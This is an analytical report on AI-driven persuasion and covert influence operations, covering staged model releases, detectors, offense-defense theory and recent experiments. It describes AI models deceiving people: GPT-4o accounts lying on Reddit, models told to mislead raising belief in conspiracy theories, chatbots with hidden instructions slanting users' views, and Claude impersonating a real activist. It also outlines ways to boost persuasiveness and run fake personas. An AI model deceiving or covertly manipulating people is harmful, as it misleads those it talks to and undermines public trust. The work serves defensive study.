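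Given the polls, a large, late and one-sided effect, such as a ten-point swing in the closest races, is unlikely. But hardly anyone who studies political advertising would have expected one. Argyle notes that the average effect of an American political campaign is often zero, with or without AI. A campaign could learn much more by randomly choosing which voters its chatbot contacts, then surveying both groups and comparing their turnout records.

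### How far covert operations spread

Investigators rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020, before joining OpenAI. It has six categories:

1. The operation stays on one platform and within one community.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond one community on each.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
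4. It leaves social media, and mainstream media repeat it.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence.

In its first report on such operations, in 2024, OpenAI rated none of the five above 2. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Based on these scores, Tadepalli calls the operations "*hilariously* ineffective".

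In October 2026, OpenAI gave its first high ratings, a 5 for the Russian operation behind the fake Social Research Center and a 4 for the Iranian one. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes what they achieved. During protests in Bolivia in May, the Russian group circulated a forged recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz, and the government officially denied the claim. The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and got almost 100 articles into about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, but many of the articles drew few comments or reactions.

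The scale measures how far a message travels, not whether anyone believes it, so an operation rated 5 may have persuaded very few people. A denial does show that officials took the rumor seriously, and it takes up their time. Neither operation depended on unusually eloquent text. The Russians had local employees and a forged voice, and the Iranians needed articles good enough for an editor to accept. Both reached people by borrowing credibility from individuals and institutions that already had an audience.

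Anthropic has found state propagandists using its models too. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) cites the company's September report, in which Iranian propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and a former editor at Russia's Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles. This is mostly office work that makes an operation cheaper to run, and it's unclear whether the output influences public opinion.

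Most operations that OpenAI tracks still get a 1 or 2, and two high ratings are too few to show a trend. But OpenAI can only rate the operations it catches, so the figures might leave out those that were good at hiding.

### Is attention a barrier or a skill?

Tadepalli and Simon both attribute the gap between experiments and real campaigns to attention. People in an experiment have agreed to read long, dense messages and, in Tadepalli's view, probably don't hold their opinions very strongly. They also trust the AI by default. A real canvasser first has to get people to listen. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving is useful but not transformative, and most of the money evidently goes to reaching voters rather than arguing with them.

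Some evidence is less favorable to their view. Simon also reports that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more effective than single messages, so a single message still had about two-thirds of the effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. If that finding holds, an attacker may not need a 14-minute conversation, although people still have to read the message.

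AI also did better outside the laboratory in one uncontrolled case. Linch describes how Zurich researchers secretly let GPT-4o argue on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. It reached the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, compared with roughly the 78th when contractors rated similar arguments for OpenAI. The accounts lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counselor. Ethical experimenters don't allow such lies, but real attackers would use them, so laboratory studies may underestimate how persuasive attackers can be. However, the forum's users had come to hear arguments, so the case doesn't show that AI can win the attention of people who would rather be left alone.

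Linch agrees that current AI has had little effect on the world, and points out that people in sales and marketing have adopted it much more slowly than software engineers. But Simon and Tadepalli treat attention as an obstacle outside the model, while Linch sees it as another skill that future models could learn. Linch uses "persuasion" broadly, to include building relationships, leading movements and shaping what people think others believe. For example, a general who thinks all the other generals support a coup may join it without hearing a good argument. A system that surpassed the best politicians at these kinds of persuasion would also be better at getting attention, since that is a large part of what politicians do.

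Both views are plausible. Simon and Tadepalli describe current systems, and nothing in the midterms contradicts them. But their evidence doesn't show whether the obstacle will last, because models' ability to write policy arguments and their ability to get strangers to reply may improve at different times. Linch has recently become somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI research is fully automated.

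### What this means for withholding a model

If campaigns are limited mainly by reach, withholding more persuasive models protects people less than the experiments suggest. The texting campaign produced an average shift of 0.17 points. With a model only two-thirds as persuasive, the shift would be about 0.11. A phone company could achieve the same reduction by blocking a third of the texts, without early access to new models. And if extra claims bring diminishing returns, a new model that only supplies more of them may not add much to what attackers already have.

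Eloquence matters more when the persuader already has the audience's attention. A scammer who has been writing to a lonely person for weeks has it, and so does a foreign agent cultivating one official. Companies that run popular chatbots get it most easily, because people come to them with questions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could flow to these companies, which can choose the positions their models argue for. Defender-first access doesn't address that risk, because the developer has the model before any defender does.

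All of these dialogue experiments recruited people who had agreed to take part, so a developer can't learn from them whether a new model gets more strangers to answer a message or keeps them talking for a month. If the limit on persuasion today is getting and holding people's attention, a large improvement in those abilities would be a better reason to delay a release than a few more points of attitude change in a paid conversation.

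## Can developers keep a tool of influence from attackers?

Defenders get a head start only if attackers go without the capability for a while. AI developers first tried to keep a tool of influence from attackers in 2019, seven years before Glasswing, so there is some record of how long such tools stayed scarce and what defenders did in the meantime.

### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several coherent paragraphs. The company had trained four versions, with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It published only the smallest at first, because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. The second version followed in May, the third in August and the largest in November.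 In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) hoped this staged release would give researchers time to reduce the risks and the public time to become warier of what it reads.

Four outside groups worked with OpenAI on the larger GPT-2 models before their release, after long negotiations over the legal terms. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the output. In one group of readers, 72 percent judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI noted in August, however, that a person had picked out some of the better samples. Readers who spotted mistakes often explained them away.

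Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's center on extremism further trained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models wrote consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing, so the researchers concluded that if it flags even one or two percent of a network's posts, investigators have reason to suspect that the network uses a language model.

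OpenAI also built its own detector, which recognized the largest model's text about 95 percent of the time. The company thought a working system would need 99.9 percent or better. To see why, suppose the model wrote 1 percent of a million posts, and the detector misclassifies 5 percent of the model's posts and 5 percent of human ones. It catches 9,500 of the model's 10,000 posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five of every six flagged posts were written by people.

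By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish a copy after talking with other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Others had released larger models by the time OpenAI released the full version, and OpenAI completed its staged release mainly to give the field a full test case.

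By the end of the nine months, defenders knew more about the threat, but no protection had reached the public before the model did. OpenAI published the detector together with the full model and acknowledged that attackers could use the detector to evade detection. Some of the defensive work didn't require the model. In May, OpenAI had published text samples from all four versions, which anyone could use to train a detector.

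OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 was misused. The staged release may have helped, or the model may not have been reliable enough to be useful. On the forums OpenAI monitored, the people who talked about misusing it seemed to understand little about machine learning, and their interest faded within months. Solaiman and colleagues expected the delay to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skill, and they couldn't observe what governments were doing.

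### Grover, the generator as detector

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had the same worry but argued for releasing such models. In May 2019 they presented Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, readers' ratings of their trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, reported that Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, with an accuracy of 92 percent compared with 73 percent for the best alternative.

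The explanation Zellers and colleagues give is that a generator usually avoids the least likely words to keep its text readable. Human writers use such words now and then, so a long article without any looks suspicious. A detector built from the same model can best identify which words the generator would have avoided. They concluded that if developers keep generators private, there will be "little recourse" against attackers who build their own. Training the largest Grover model cost about $25,000. They shared the models with researchers first and planned a public release.

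One of their results supports giving defenders the stronger model. Accuracy was above 98 percent when the detector was larger than the generator, and below 81 percent when it was smaller. But the detector had also learned from thousands of the generator's articles. When it learned from at most a few hundred of these, and the rest came from a weaker version of Grover, accuracy was about 78 percent.

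Solaiman and colleagues disagreed with parts of this. In their tests, a model that can't generate articles detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 detector of the same size. They also pointed out that a public generator enables misuse while the defenses remain imperfect. Another problem is that Grover learned to distinguish machine writing from human writing rather than false from true. This was a reasonable shortcut when few honest authors used AI, but today it would flag a great deal of legitimate text.

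### Voice Engine and the warning to banks

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that imitates a speaker from a 15-second recording. In March 2024, its *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* announced that the company would preview the model but not release it widely for now. It urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. It also recommended educating the public and developing ways to trace where a recording came from.

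The early users that OpenAI named included an educational software company, a video translation service and a hospital, which restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech. All had good uses for synthetic voices, but none was a bank, a phone company or an election office. Defenders like these got a warning instead of early access.

Voice cloning wasn't scarce either. Fortune (2024) reported that start-ups already sold it and that somebody had sent thousands of New Hampshire voters robocalls imitating President Biden. Sixteen months after OpenAI's warning, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference it was terrifying that some financial institutions apparently still accepted voiceprints as proof of identity, according to Fortune (2025). By 2026, OpenAI offered voice cloning only to eligible customers and required a recording of the speaker's consent,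 while xAI advertised cloning from a few seconds of audio.

Holding Voice Engine back may have prevented some fraud, because OpenAI's version could have reached many more people than a start-up's. But the banks that still used voiceprints in 2025 could have stopped using them at any time, without access to a model.

### How long would attackers have to wait?

Defenders' head start ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model matches the one being withheld. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only months in general ability, but measures of general ability don't show how large the gap is for persuasion.

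A few months may not give defenders enough time. OpenAI's partners had up to nine months with GPT-2 and produced studies. Some banks still hadn't replaced voiceprints after 16 months.

The delay could be longer if the model stays private. Some developers copy a strong model by training their own on its answers, a practice called distillation. If only a few defenders can query the model, there are fewer answers to copy. But a leak would end the delay immediately. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run the model. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman and colleagues had warned that each additional partner makes a leak or a hack more likely.

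### Persuasion may not need the best model

An attacker may not need a model that matches the best one on general benchmarks. In their 2025 experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times more computing power in a model's initial training makes it 1.6 points more persuasive, and using a hundred times more adds 3.2 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size and differ in how OpenAI trained them afterwards, were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence also raised its average effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a bare request to be persuasive.

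The researchers also added a second model to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from several options. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 to about 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They estimate that gaining three points by scaling up the model instead would take nearly 80 times more computing power. The same method added only 0.6 points on average to commercial models, so it most helps those who start with a weak model.

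Repeating this would take an attacker some work. The second model learned from more than 56,000 conversations with research participants whose opinions the researchers had measured. The researchers also built it by training GPT-4o through OpenAI's commercial service, and OpenAI could refuse such a job. But open-weight models have since improved enough that an attacker may no longer need OpenAI.

The requirements for mass content are probably lower still. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested four models that can run on ordinary computers. Each model replied to 180 Reddit discussions as eight political personas, from far left to far right. Across the 11,520 replies, most of the variation in behavior came from the persona description, not the choice of model. Replies to counterarguments followed the persona's ideology more closely and were more extreme.

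No human rated these replies, so the experiment doesn't show that they would persuade anyone. The judge was also a small model, of the same type as one of the four that wrote the replies, and it may have rated them too highly. Still, staying in character is most of what a fake commenter has to do. Olejnik concludes that defenders should focus on detecting campaigns and put less effort into restricting access to models. The consistency that makes the personas useful might also make them easier to detect, because real people are less consistent.

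### Which models do operators use?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nine of the cases are influence operations. The operators used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and none used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The report's only misuse of Fable or Mythos was an attempt at distillation.

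This doesn't prove that operators had no use for something better. For much of the period only selected organizations could use Mythos, and Anthropic can't count the operations it missed. How the operators used the models is more informative. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles, many rewritten from real journalism, in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. A Kenyan operator chose the political messages beforehand and used Claude to make batches of 50 posts sound spontaneous. These operators wanted volume and a natural tone, and most of the content reached few real people. It is hard to see what they would have gained from a model that argues better.

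In one case, however, a more persuasive model could well have done more harm. Operators linked to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, had Claude impersonate a real activist and hold live political conversations with his contacts. The contacts apparently didn't know about the impersonation, so the operators already had their attention and trust.

Banning operators has had limited success. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but three Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude anyway, and one person working alone in Bangladesh went through 29 accounts. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI shared a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. If one developer withholds a model, an operator may switch to the closest substitute from another. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), also notes that threat activity seldom stays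 on one platform. OpenAI has continued to find covert operators among its own users. In August, its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described Russian accounts that promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel.

Many covert operators evidently use commercial services even though the provider can watch them and cut them off, a risk that Olejnik had expected to keep them away. Anthropic sometimes sees a campaign while operators are still planning it, whereas a social media company usually notices only once the posts are circulating. Defenders would lose this advantage if stricter controls drove operators to open-weight models.

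GoLaxy, a Chinese company, seems to have built artificial personas that adapt their messages to the audience, using several tools that include an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The evidence comes from internal documents leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University and described in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*. The documents also mention profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. GoLaxy denies the claims, and Axios couldn't verify the documents. If they are authentic, no American developer could have stopped the project by withholding a model or detected it in its own logs.

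### What if a superhuman persuader were scarce?

All of this evidence comes from systems that are, at most, somewhat better than expert humans. Someone who favors withholding could argue that a much better persuader would be harder for attackers to replace. It might depend on training methods that only one company has, or on skills that small models lack, such as maintaining a relationship over months. Attackers would then have nothing comparable for a while, and denying them the model would matter far more than it does now.

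This is plausible, and two findings from the 2025 experiments support it. Larger models were more persuasive than smaller ones with the same later training, so a small model with clever training may stay behind a large one that gets equally clever training. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful actors with privileged access to the best methods could gain a substantial advantage. They also found that training open-weight models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study added only 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. An attacker who stole transcripts from a superhuman persuader might therefore be unable to imitate it, although a much better persuader's transcripts could also be more instructive.

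Keeping a highly persuasive model scarce might not work for long or help much. People may have psychological limits to how far a conversation can move them, so the best possible persuader might not be far better than a good one. A rival could also develop an equally persuasive model within months without copying anything. And the developer would still have the model, as would any governments and partners it chose to share it with.

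Scarcity is also a stronger reason to withhold a model than to share it with defenders. Each defender with access is another possible source of leaks, so sharing is justified only if defenders can do something with the model that they can't do with a warning, a set of samples or an older version. The banks in 2024 needed only the warning, and a team training a detector might manage with samples.

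A developer can test whether a new model is scarce in this sense before releasing it. OpenAI did a simple version of this test in 2019, when readers gave the largest GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest, which was already public, 6.72. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest model. A fair test today would compare the new model with the best open-weight model after someone has given it good instructions and trained it to persuade. Comparing it with the unmodified open-weight model would make withholding the new model look more useful than it is.

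## Does persuasion favor the attacker or the defender?

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war, compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing or undoing it. If an army must spend $3 million to overcome defenses that cost $1 million, defense has the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that in 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the balance in two ways. One is how much an attacker's spending achieves compared with a defender's, and the other is how much either side gains by moving first.

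Giving defenders access first achieves little if each dollar of defense offsets only a few cents of attack, so its value also depends on the relative costs of attack and defense. Those costs vary between fields. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that the same AI system can favor offense in one area and defense in another.

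### What happens when both sides improve

AI makes both attackers and defenders more productive, which can change the balance even if they improve equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a simple model of software flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and both sides search independently. The attacker can only use flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have A × (10 − D) / 10 usable flaws. That is 0.9 if each side finds one flaw, 2.5 if each finds five, and zero if each finds all ten.

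So better tools help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps that the invader can break through, but a large enough one can hold the whole line.

Two of the conditions behind this pattern are doubtful for persuasion. The first is that defenders can eventually cover every point of attack. A program has a finite number of flaws, but people can always invent another false claim. The second is that fully covering a point stops the attack there, but someone who has heard an excellent rebuttal may still believe the claim. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave deception-based attacks to future work, so extending their model to persuasion is speculative.

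Their account of missile defense may be a closer match for persuasion. Interceptors sometimes miss, so if both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many get through. As an invented example, suppose an attacker sends a false message to 1,000 people and convinces 5 percent of them, and a rebuttal wins back 60 percent of those. With one rebuttal per message, 20 people remain convinced. If both sides send ten times as much, 200 remain convinced. To keep the number at 20, defenders would have to send about 35,000 rebuttals against 10,000 messages. This assumes every rebuttal works as well as the first, but a third or fourth would probably work less well.

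Defenders do better if they can stop many messages at a common source. A platform that closes an account prevents everything the account would have posted, however easy AI has made the writing.

### When does knowledge help the defender?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing AI research helps people misuse it more than it helps others stop them. They were responding to the debate over GPT-2. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, while Grover's developers drew on the same field to argue for openness.

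Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these ideas transfer well, because software is unusually easy to repair. In other fields, knowledge can be much more useful to attackers than to defenders. For example, the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys and replace the locks by hand.

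They list factors that decide who benefits. For a software flaw and for one persuasion technique, packing a conversation with factual claims, these factors give quite different answers:

| Factor | Software flaw | Packing a conversation with claims |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Often, because there is a constant supply of flaws to find | Yes, a short instruction to a public model is enough |
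| Can attackers apply it? | Some flaws take great skill to exploit, others only a ready-made program | Easily, once somebody is listening |
| Does it help defenders find a solution? | Yes, it shows them which code to change | A little, since they know to expect many claims but not which ones |
| Who will work on a solution? | The software's owner and security firms | Fact-checkers, platforms and some AI developers |
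| Does an effective solution exist? | Usually, and it removes the flaw completely | Only partial ones, because people need to respond to evidence |
| Can the solution reach everyone? | Often, through automatic updates | Mostly one person at a time, though a developer can change its own chatbot for all users |

In persuasion, the defender's position is weakest on whether a solution exists and whether it can spread. In one case Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, criminals used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the phone. The attack worked because people recognize each other by voice, a useful habit that they don't want to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe expect such social weaknesses to be harder to fix, on average, than software flaws.

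In many cases they expect some technical, institutional or behavioral solution to work for social systems, and the call-back rule for payments is a good example. But they are skeptical of simply warning the public, since people who learn to distrust what they read may also stop believing things that are true.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider publication, which gives everyone the knowledge. Giving defenders early access is better in this respect because attackers gain nothing for a while, but it doesn't make a solution any easier to spread.

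### Reasons to think offense leads

Corsi and colleagues think attackers often have a natural advantage with AI, because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. Their example is disinformation made with deepfake tools, which are fairly easy to get. One person can publish a forged recording of a candidate in an afternoon. To respond, the campaign has to show that the recording is fake, persuade several platforms to label or remove it, and get news organizations to report the correction.

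False claims also take little work to produce because nobody has to research them. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, expects political actors to shape attitudes by generating large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information, without psychological profiling. But AI has made checking claims easier too. In the conspiracy experiments described below, a model with web access rated 95,707 claims for accuracy. Getting the results to the people who heard the false claims is harder.

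Attackers also choose the subject and the moment. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that offense has the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defense does. Three of the arguments for offense are that attackers choose whom to strike, when to strike and what they want to achieve, and these apply to persuasion at least as well. Because most persuasive effects fade, an operator can save a false story for the last days before a vote, while defenders have to be ready for many possible stories for months.

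Another argument, that an attacker needs only one success, applies less widely. It holds for an attacker who wants to deceive a single official or accounts clerk, but one who wants to change the result of a national election may have to succeed many thousands of times.

Ginis and Klein warn that a successful attack on opinion may also go unnoticed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-enabled scams and fraud as well documented but finds little systematic data on how common or severe they are, even though victims lose money. Defenders against persuasion have even less evidence, so they may not respond in time or learn which of their responses work.

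### Reasons to think defense leads

The simplest reason to think persuasion favors the defender is that most people are hard to persuade. Advertisers, political campaigns and governments have refined their techniques for generations, but their results are often modest. Jones and Bergen suggest that language models might therefore add very little. The experiments in which AI beat professional persuaders are evidence against this, but only for people who have agreed to talk.

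Rival messages can also offset each other. Hackenburg and colleagues note that important decisions about laws, investments and policies usually involve competing parties who all try to persuade the same people. If every party gets a better persuader, the result may change little. This requires someone on the other side to be paying attention and have the means to respond. A presidential candidate has a staff for this, but a small charity or a local water company may not.

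Legitimate institutions also have some advantages, which correspond to Lohn's argument that cyberattackers are illegitimate. A health service can speak under its own name, answer questions and correct itself later. A covert operator has to invent or steal an identity, and loses it when exposed. The health service's advantages only help with people who already trust it.

Large operations also leave traces. Lohn notes that defenders can observe their own networks, attacks take time, and attackers have to get past every layer of defense. Social media platforms have similar advantages. An operator with 500 fake accounts has to register them, give each one a history, keep them posting and make them support each other. The platform can see when and from where they log in, and one careless link between accounts may expose them all. An operator who holds a single private conversation leaves far fewer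 traces, and the target may be the only other person who can see them.

Lohn concludes that cyber conflict is too varied to say whether AI will help offense or defense overall. Persuasion is probably no simpler. The arguments for defense are strongest when an operation is large and public, and weaker when it is small, private or aimed at people without organized opponents.

### Does truth have an edge?

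If true claims were easier to defend than false ones, defenders could win even with the same model as the attackers. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated it again. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

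The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against, a difference that was not statistically significant. Standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, was also about equally persuasive in both directions (11.9 points for and 12.9 against). On average, then, the truth had no persuasive advantage. Participants rated the misleading arguments for the theory as stronger and thought they contained more new information.

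The truthful conversations produced more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against the theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The misleading conversations were more likely to change beliefs slightly, leaving people thinking the theory might have some truth to it. A small change may be enough for an attacker who wants to create doubt about, say, an election result.

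The researchers then told participants about the deception and had a second chatbot rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it started. This is encouraging, but the second chatbot had advantages that defenders usually lack. It reached every misled participant immediately, and it had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions to mislead.

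In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The misleading effect fell to 4.6 points, while the debunking effect remained at 11.0. In about 15 percent of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often it argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, it had 64 percent of the standard model's effect, apparently because it chose suggestive facts and left out the context. A fact-checker who looked at each claim separately could easily miss this.

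An attacker would leave out the instruction, so much depends on what developers build into their models. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told four newer models to mislead people and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories and lowered belief by 14 points. A developer can therefore give truth an advantage without giving anyone early access, but this protects people only from misuse of that developer's own models.

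Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to publish them. Debunking reduced the share who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share who would publish one against it by 22.2 points. The misleading conversations had much less effect. Those with Claude and Grok increased the share who would publish a supporting post by under nine points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking changed the posts about three times as much as misleading did.

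People may be more careful about what they endorse in public than about what they believe. If so, corrections would spread further from person to person than the false claims they correct. But nobody actually published anything, and an operator with fake accounts doesn't need victims to share the message.

The experiments also left out people with firm views, since every participant began with a rating between 25 and 75. So they don't show whether a model can make a committed skeptic believe a conspiracy theory, which may be much harder than persuading someone undecided.

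### Open debate and covert influence

If attackers and defenders had the same model, their effects would roughly cancel out in an open debate, where both sides address the same people about a question that everybody knows is in dispute. Costello and colleagues think debunkers might even have an advantage because of what people are willing to share. The result also depends on how much each side spends, so equal access doesn't guarantee equal influence.

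Suppose defenders get a more persuasive model six months early. They might win more arguments during those months, but then attackers would catch up, and most of the opinions defenders had changed would drift back. To gain something as lasting as a software patch, defenders would have to use those months to build a protection that still works once both sides are equally persuasive.

Covert influence is different because the target doesn't know that two sides are competing to persuade them. People who hear a candidate's speech expect the opponent to disagree, and can look up the reply. When operators used Claude to impersonate an Iranian activist, the activist's contacts had no reason to look for an opposing view, and defenders couldn't reply unless they knew about the conversation.

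But hiding the attempt to persuade also makes persuasion harder. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot app and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot began to look for natural openings to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. A second group used an ordinary chatbot throughout. A third group did the same, then had one conversation at the end of the eight weeks with a chatbot that openly challenged their position.

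Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Counted as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts are about 1 and 21 percentage points. The stealth effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered the subject. Earlier in the project, they had paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot, and some of these users got a version with hidden instructions to present social media favorably. The hidden instructions moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.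 So hidden persuasion can work moderately well once people are discussing the subject.

This result is reassuring about the danger that a company might secretly slant a popular chatbot, at least on subjects that users rarely raise. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to anger its customers. The result is less reassuring about fake people. The chatbot in the experiment could mention basic income only in passing, and at most once in a relevant session, but a fake friend or journalist can bring up any subject, and the operator can choose targets who already care about it.

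Defenders against fake people gain more from finding the targets than from having better arguments. Suppose an operation raises 1,000 people's belief in a false claim by 12 points each, and defenders find 100 of them. If a correction returns those 100 to their original belief, the average increase across all 1,000 falls to 10.8 points. If a better model's correction leaves them 6 points below their original belief, the average is still 10.2. But if defenders find 500 of the targets and use the ordinary correction, the average falls to 6. Early access to a more persuasive model would improve the corrections, but it is much less clear that it would help defenders find the targets.

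## Who would the defenders be, and who would choose them?

When someone reports a flaw in PHP, it is obvious who should fix it. A covert influence campaign has no maintainer. The people who discover it usually can't remove it, and the company that could remove it may not have noticed it or may not want to act. A developer who wanted to give a persuasive model to defenders first would have at least seven kinds of organization to choose from:

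| Defender | What it can do | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Platform integrity teams | Remove accounts and posts, and expose the network behind them | They control one platform, and their employer decides how hard they look |
| AI developers' threat-intelligence teams | Ban operators from the developer's models, expose them and tip off others | They can't remove posts or see what open-weight models produce |
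| Government units | Expose foreign operations, warn the public and sometimes go to court | Free-speech law and public distrust |
| Academic and nonprofit investigators | Expose operations and advise platforms | They depend on grants and on data from platforms |
| Fact-checkers | Correct false claims | They mostly start after a claim has spread |
| Election officials | Warn voters and correct false claims about voting | Few can detect a foreign campaign themselves |
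| Newsrooms | Reject planted articles, expose operations and report corrections | They reach mainly their own audience |

Companies are mostly the ones that can take accounts or access away from an operator, and everyone else has to convince them or the public. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) notes that social media and AI companies have caught foreign operations by spotting coordinated bots and monitoring suspicious use of APIs, the connections through which other programs use an AI model. The companies largely decide for themselves whether to do this.

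X seems to put less effort into stopping influence campaigns than it once did. *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company used to try to stop organized campaigns as soon as they appeared anywhere on the platform, but now tries to counter them when they reach Community Notes, its system of user-written corrections. A note appears only if users broadly agree on it, so an operator can block one by having fake accounts disagree. Early access to a better model won't help X if the company has mostly stopped looking for campaigns.

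### What remains in the United States

The federal government used to pass information between many of these groups. Since late 2024 it has closed or shrunk most of the offices that did this:

- The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, shut down in December 2024 after Congress did not renew it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025, as The Japan Times (2025) reported. Rubio put the office's cost at more than $50 million a year, according to The Christian Post.
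- The FBI closed a task force that investigated foreign deception and shared what it learned with state officials and social media companies.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the spy agencies, shed more than 500 people between January and August 2025, roughly 30 percent of its staff. It then moved the work of its Foreign Malign Influence Center to other offices, which ODNI expected to save at least $7 million a year.
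- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has lost about a third of its workforce, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation about elections. The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million and could lead to 900 more layoffs, according to Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*.

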